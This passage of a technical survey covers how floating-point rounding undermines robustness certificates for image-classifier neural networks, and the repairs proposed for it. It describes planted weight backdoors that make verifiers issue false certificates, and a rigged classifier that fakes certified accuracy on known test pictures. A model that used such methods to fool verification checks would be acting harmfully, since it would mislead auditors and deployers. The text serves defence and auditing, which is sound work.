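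They also found a simple defence, changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The accuracy stayed the same, but the two large weights no longer cancelled. In about half of the altered networks, this permanently disabled the backdoor. In one where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test pictures. The deployer should then release the altered network, since that is the one the verifier checked. In single precision, a change of one part in a billion would be lost to rounding, so a deployer would need a larger one. One part in a million changes 2²⁴ by up to 17, which is enough to outweigh the 1.

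Other attacks need no access to training. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran networks with five standard implementations of convolution, the operation that slides small filters across a picture. They darkened each test picture until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched for a counterexample by making tiny random changes. They found one in 82 of 320 cases.

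The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds more, produced 32 of these failures in 64 cases. Another convolution algorithm on the same graphics processor produced nine. Changing the algorithm can therefore make a proof false even when the weights and hardware stay the same.

Looser verifiers are safer against this kind of failure. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures and none of the darkened ones, because its bounds left some room for error. But Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN with a network they designed for the purpose.

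*Getting a-Round Guarantees* attacks certificates for unmodified test pictures. The attack moves straight toward the decision boundary, stops just inside the certified radius, and tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point numbers. On an ordinary MNIST network, a verifier based on the same kind of optimisation program as MIPVerify issued false certificates for 15.83% of the pictures attacked. The figure for β-CROWN, a bound-based verifier, was 2.6% on a very small network.

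These rates are a poor guide to how often a typical deployment would fail. For the neural networks, the researchers first found an adversarial image close to the boundary and then asked the verifier to certify exactly that distance, while a deployer normally fixes one radius for all images. They also measured the distance in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round it down. Under a stricter test for linear classifiers, which required the true distance to be within the radius, the highest success rate on classifiers trained on MNIST fell from 23.24% to 0.16%, and the rate on random classifiers fell from about 50% to about 5%.

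Calculating the radius with intervals and reporting the lower end is more reliable than subtracting a small constant from each radius. The interval method reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero. A small constant may not cover the rounding error, which reached about 1,000 in one constructed linear classifier with inputs in the billions.

### Accidental faults and planted ones

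*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often rounding causes problems by accident. Murray, who helped develop the formally verified certifier, looked for false certificates on three of the image networks it was built for.

False certificates exist for these networks in single precision, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The radii people use for these networks are at least 70,000 times larger. At those larger radii, a search around ordinary test images found no false certificates. The search could have missed some, but they cannot be common.

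A rough calculation suggests the same. A Lipschitz certifier subtracts the Lipschitz constant times the radius from the margin, and rounding matters only if the remainder is tiny. If the remainder is spread evenly between 0 and 5, and rounding can change it by at most 0.000005, about one certificate in a million is at risk. Jia and Rinard's most difficult success overcame a margin of 0.00032, and an error of that size would raise the estimate to 64 in a million. Both figures are far below the sampling error rate permitted for a smoothed classifier with α = 0.001, which is 1,000 in a million.

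Half precision keeps only 11 binary digits, so its rounding errors are 8,192 times larger than those of single precision. This raises the share of certificates at risk in this example from one in a million to about 0.8%. In Murray's tests, the half-precision networks failed at radii of up to 0.009, which is no longer negligible next to a standard radius of 0.141.

An attacker who controls the weights can cause failures at standard radii even in single precision. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so the network loses the finer differences between pictures. The rounding error in its output grew by about six orders of magnitude.

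The altered network still classified 98.33% of test digits correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verified certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 pictures, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. The same change produced 204 false certificates for a network that recognises clothing and 370 for a CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of all the certificates issued for the latter. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

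Rounding therefore poses little risk at ordinary radii for a company that trains its own network in single precision. But the company cannot rely on the same statistics if it accepts a network from a supplier, because the altered network's accuracy tests and certificates both looked normal.

### Making smoothing exact

Randomized smoothing is affected by rounding differently. Its theorem relies on noisy copies of two nearby pictures looking much alike, but in floating-point arithmetic, the last few digits of a noisy copy can reveal which picture it came from.

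*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a one-line classifier that receives a false certificate because of rounding. The classifier takes a number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and answers 1 if the result is exactly x. In exact arithmetic the answer would always be 1. With rounding, it is 1 for practically all noisy copies of 210/255 but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The standard software certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed answer is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

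The trick also works with pictures. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, even though each picture has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could combine this classifier with a normal network, so that the fake certificates appear only on test pictures it knows in advance. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which car makers programmed engines to recognise an emissions test. An auditor can make the fraud harder by testing on pictures the company has never seen.

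Voráček and Hein fix the problem by giving the base model only whole grey levels. The software calculates the exact probability of each whole-number noise value and uses random integers to draw noise with those probabilities. Adding whole numbers of this size involves no rounding, so the last digits no longer reveal anything. The certified radius in the example then shrinks to 0.6, which is valid.

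For normal classifiers, the results hardly change. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, which is two of the 500 images. The time per image was 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82.

That timing holds only if the software draws the noise once and reuses it for every picture, which is fine for a fixed test set. A live service needs new noise for each picture so that attackers cannot predict it. Drawing new noise increased the time to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 8.65 to 129 seconds on ImageNet with 10,000 votes. Voráček and Hein regard the slower sampling as an implementation issue, so better code might reduce these times.

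### Lipschitz certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The certifier issues a certificate only if

margin − (Lipschitz constant × radius) − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ is an upper bound on that error at every other input within the radius. Suppose the margin is 0.7, the constant is 2 and the radius is 0.3. The old check subtracts 2 × 0.3 from 0.7, which leaves 0.1, so the input passes. The new check also subtracts E₁ and E₂. If they are 0.01 each, 0.08 remains and the input is still certified. If they are 0.06 each, the result is −0.02 and the input is not certified.

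The table shows how this lowers certified accuracy, in per cent. The last column uses tighter allowances, which the developer obtains by also running the network in double precision and measuring the difference.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Allowance for rounding | Allowance with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
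| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS particle physics data | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

Most of the large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from conservative bounds. The network for 62 character classes has the same design but loses less than a point. CIFAR-10 images have much larger ℓ2 norms relative to the radius, and the allowance grows with the norm. Murray's search found no false certificates for the unaltered CIFAR-10 network at its standard radius, so many of the lost certificates were probably true.

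The method takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. It issued no certificates for the three sabotaged networks at their standard radii, so a buyer would notice the problem immediately. The method also certified nothing in half precision, and it covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU.

A proof checker has confirmed Murray's theory, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The older certifier's code is verified, but it relies on an unrealistic assumption about the network. A deployer would want a program with neither weakness, which Murray leaves to future work.

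### Verifying the program code

Another way to close the gap is to verify the program that runs the network. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, doesn't specify the order of additions or the details of each function, so a verifier that reads only this file cannot determine what the computer will do. The source code contains much more of this information.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs with known correct answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11% of the programs and incorrectly for 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. Most tools could not reliably handle more than one layer.

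One of the test programs, which uses the activation function SoftSign, shows how small these faults can be. SoftSign computes x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never falls as a positive x rises. In single precision it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286, because adding 1 to the second number rounds the denominator up. A monotonicity proof for the bearing-wear estimator could fail in the same way, but a drop this small would not affect a maintenance decision. An engineer can avoid the false alarm by allowing a small tolerance in the property.

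Even a proof about source code does not cover changes the compiler makes. Some compiler settings speed up arithmetic by changing the order of additions, and the mathematical functions in the standard library vary between systems. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for those functions, but the results hardly improved. For now, verifying source code suits individual components better than whole networks.

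### Fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of a chosen step, so a computer can store and add them as integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the total is too large for the format. With 8-bit weights and activations, each product is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 products. A network that uses only such operations computes the same result on every processor, and a verifier can model it exactly.

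Jia and Rinard describe a version that still runs on floating-point hardware. For example, if all activations are multiples of 1/16 and all weights are multiples of 1/64, the exact result of a layer is a multiple of 1/1,024. If the hardware's error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever order the hardware performed the operations in.

The verifier must work on the fixed-point network, including its rounding steps, and many verifiers don't support this. Jia and Rinard note that researchers had studied training and verifying such networks much less than ordinary ones. Voráček and Hein point out that an existing integer-only smoothing method still takes its radii from the continuous normal distribution, so its certificates are approximate.

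### After quantization, a new GPU or a library update

Zombori and colleagues argue that a proof that accounts for rounding is valid only for one specific implementation. How much an update affects the proof depends on what the update changes.

| What changes | Proof that assumes exact arithmetic | Murray's certificate | Smoothing certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of additions, after a new GPU or library | Still ignores rounding; accidental failures remain very rare | Still valid | Needs new votes |
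| Convolution algorithm, such as Winograd | Still ignores rounding, which may now be larger | Does not apply | Needs new votes |
| Single to half precision | Ignores errors 8,192 times larger | Needs a new check, which no input passed in tests | Needs new votes |
| Weights reduced to 8 bits | Concerns a different network | Concerns a different network | Needs new votes |

Murray's certificate remains valid when the order of additions changes, because its error bound holds for every order, but the new system must still follow the standard rules for single precision. Some graphics processors offer a faster mode that rounds the inputs of each multiplication to about half-precision accuracy while storing the results in single precision. If an update turns this mode on, the certificate no longer applies, even though the numbers in the program are still labeled single precision.

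Smoothing handles updates to a live service best, because the service collects votes for each picture by running the deployed network on its actual hardware. Any certificate issued after an update therefore applies to the new system. Only stored certificates, such as those behind a published certified accuracy, go out of date.

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, changes a network far more than ordinary rounding does. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to multiples of 1/127, each can move by up to 0.004. For a unit that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST picture, the changes could add up to 3.1 in the worst case. A developer can reuse an old proof by bounding how much quantization changes the final scores. If the old proof guarantees that class A leads by at least 0.5 throughout the region, and quantization moves each score by at most 0.1 there, A still leads by at least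 0.3. The bound has to hold everywhere in the region, so measuring the scores on test pictures is not enough. Without such a bound, the developer has to verify the quantized network from scratch.

For smaller updates, the developer can run the same test inputs on the old and new systems and compare the scores. Differences around the sixth decimal place are normal in single precision, but a difference in the second decimal place suggests a new number format, a bug or a backdoor. *TAO* presents a protocol that could help find the cause by tracing a disagreement between two runs to a single operation. The protocol sets a tolerance for each operation in the network, based on theoretical limits and measured errors.

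Jia and Rinard recommend that every verifier that accounts for rounding state what it requires of the system that runs the network. A deployer can then compare those requirements with the number format, convolution algorithm, library version and processor in use. Some libraries automatically choose the fastest convolution algorithm each time a program starts, so the deployer may have to switch this feature off to keep the comparison valid.
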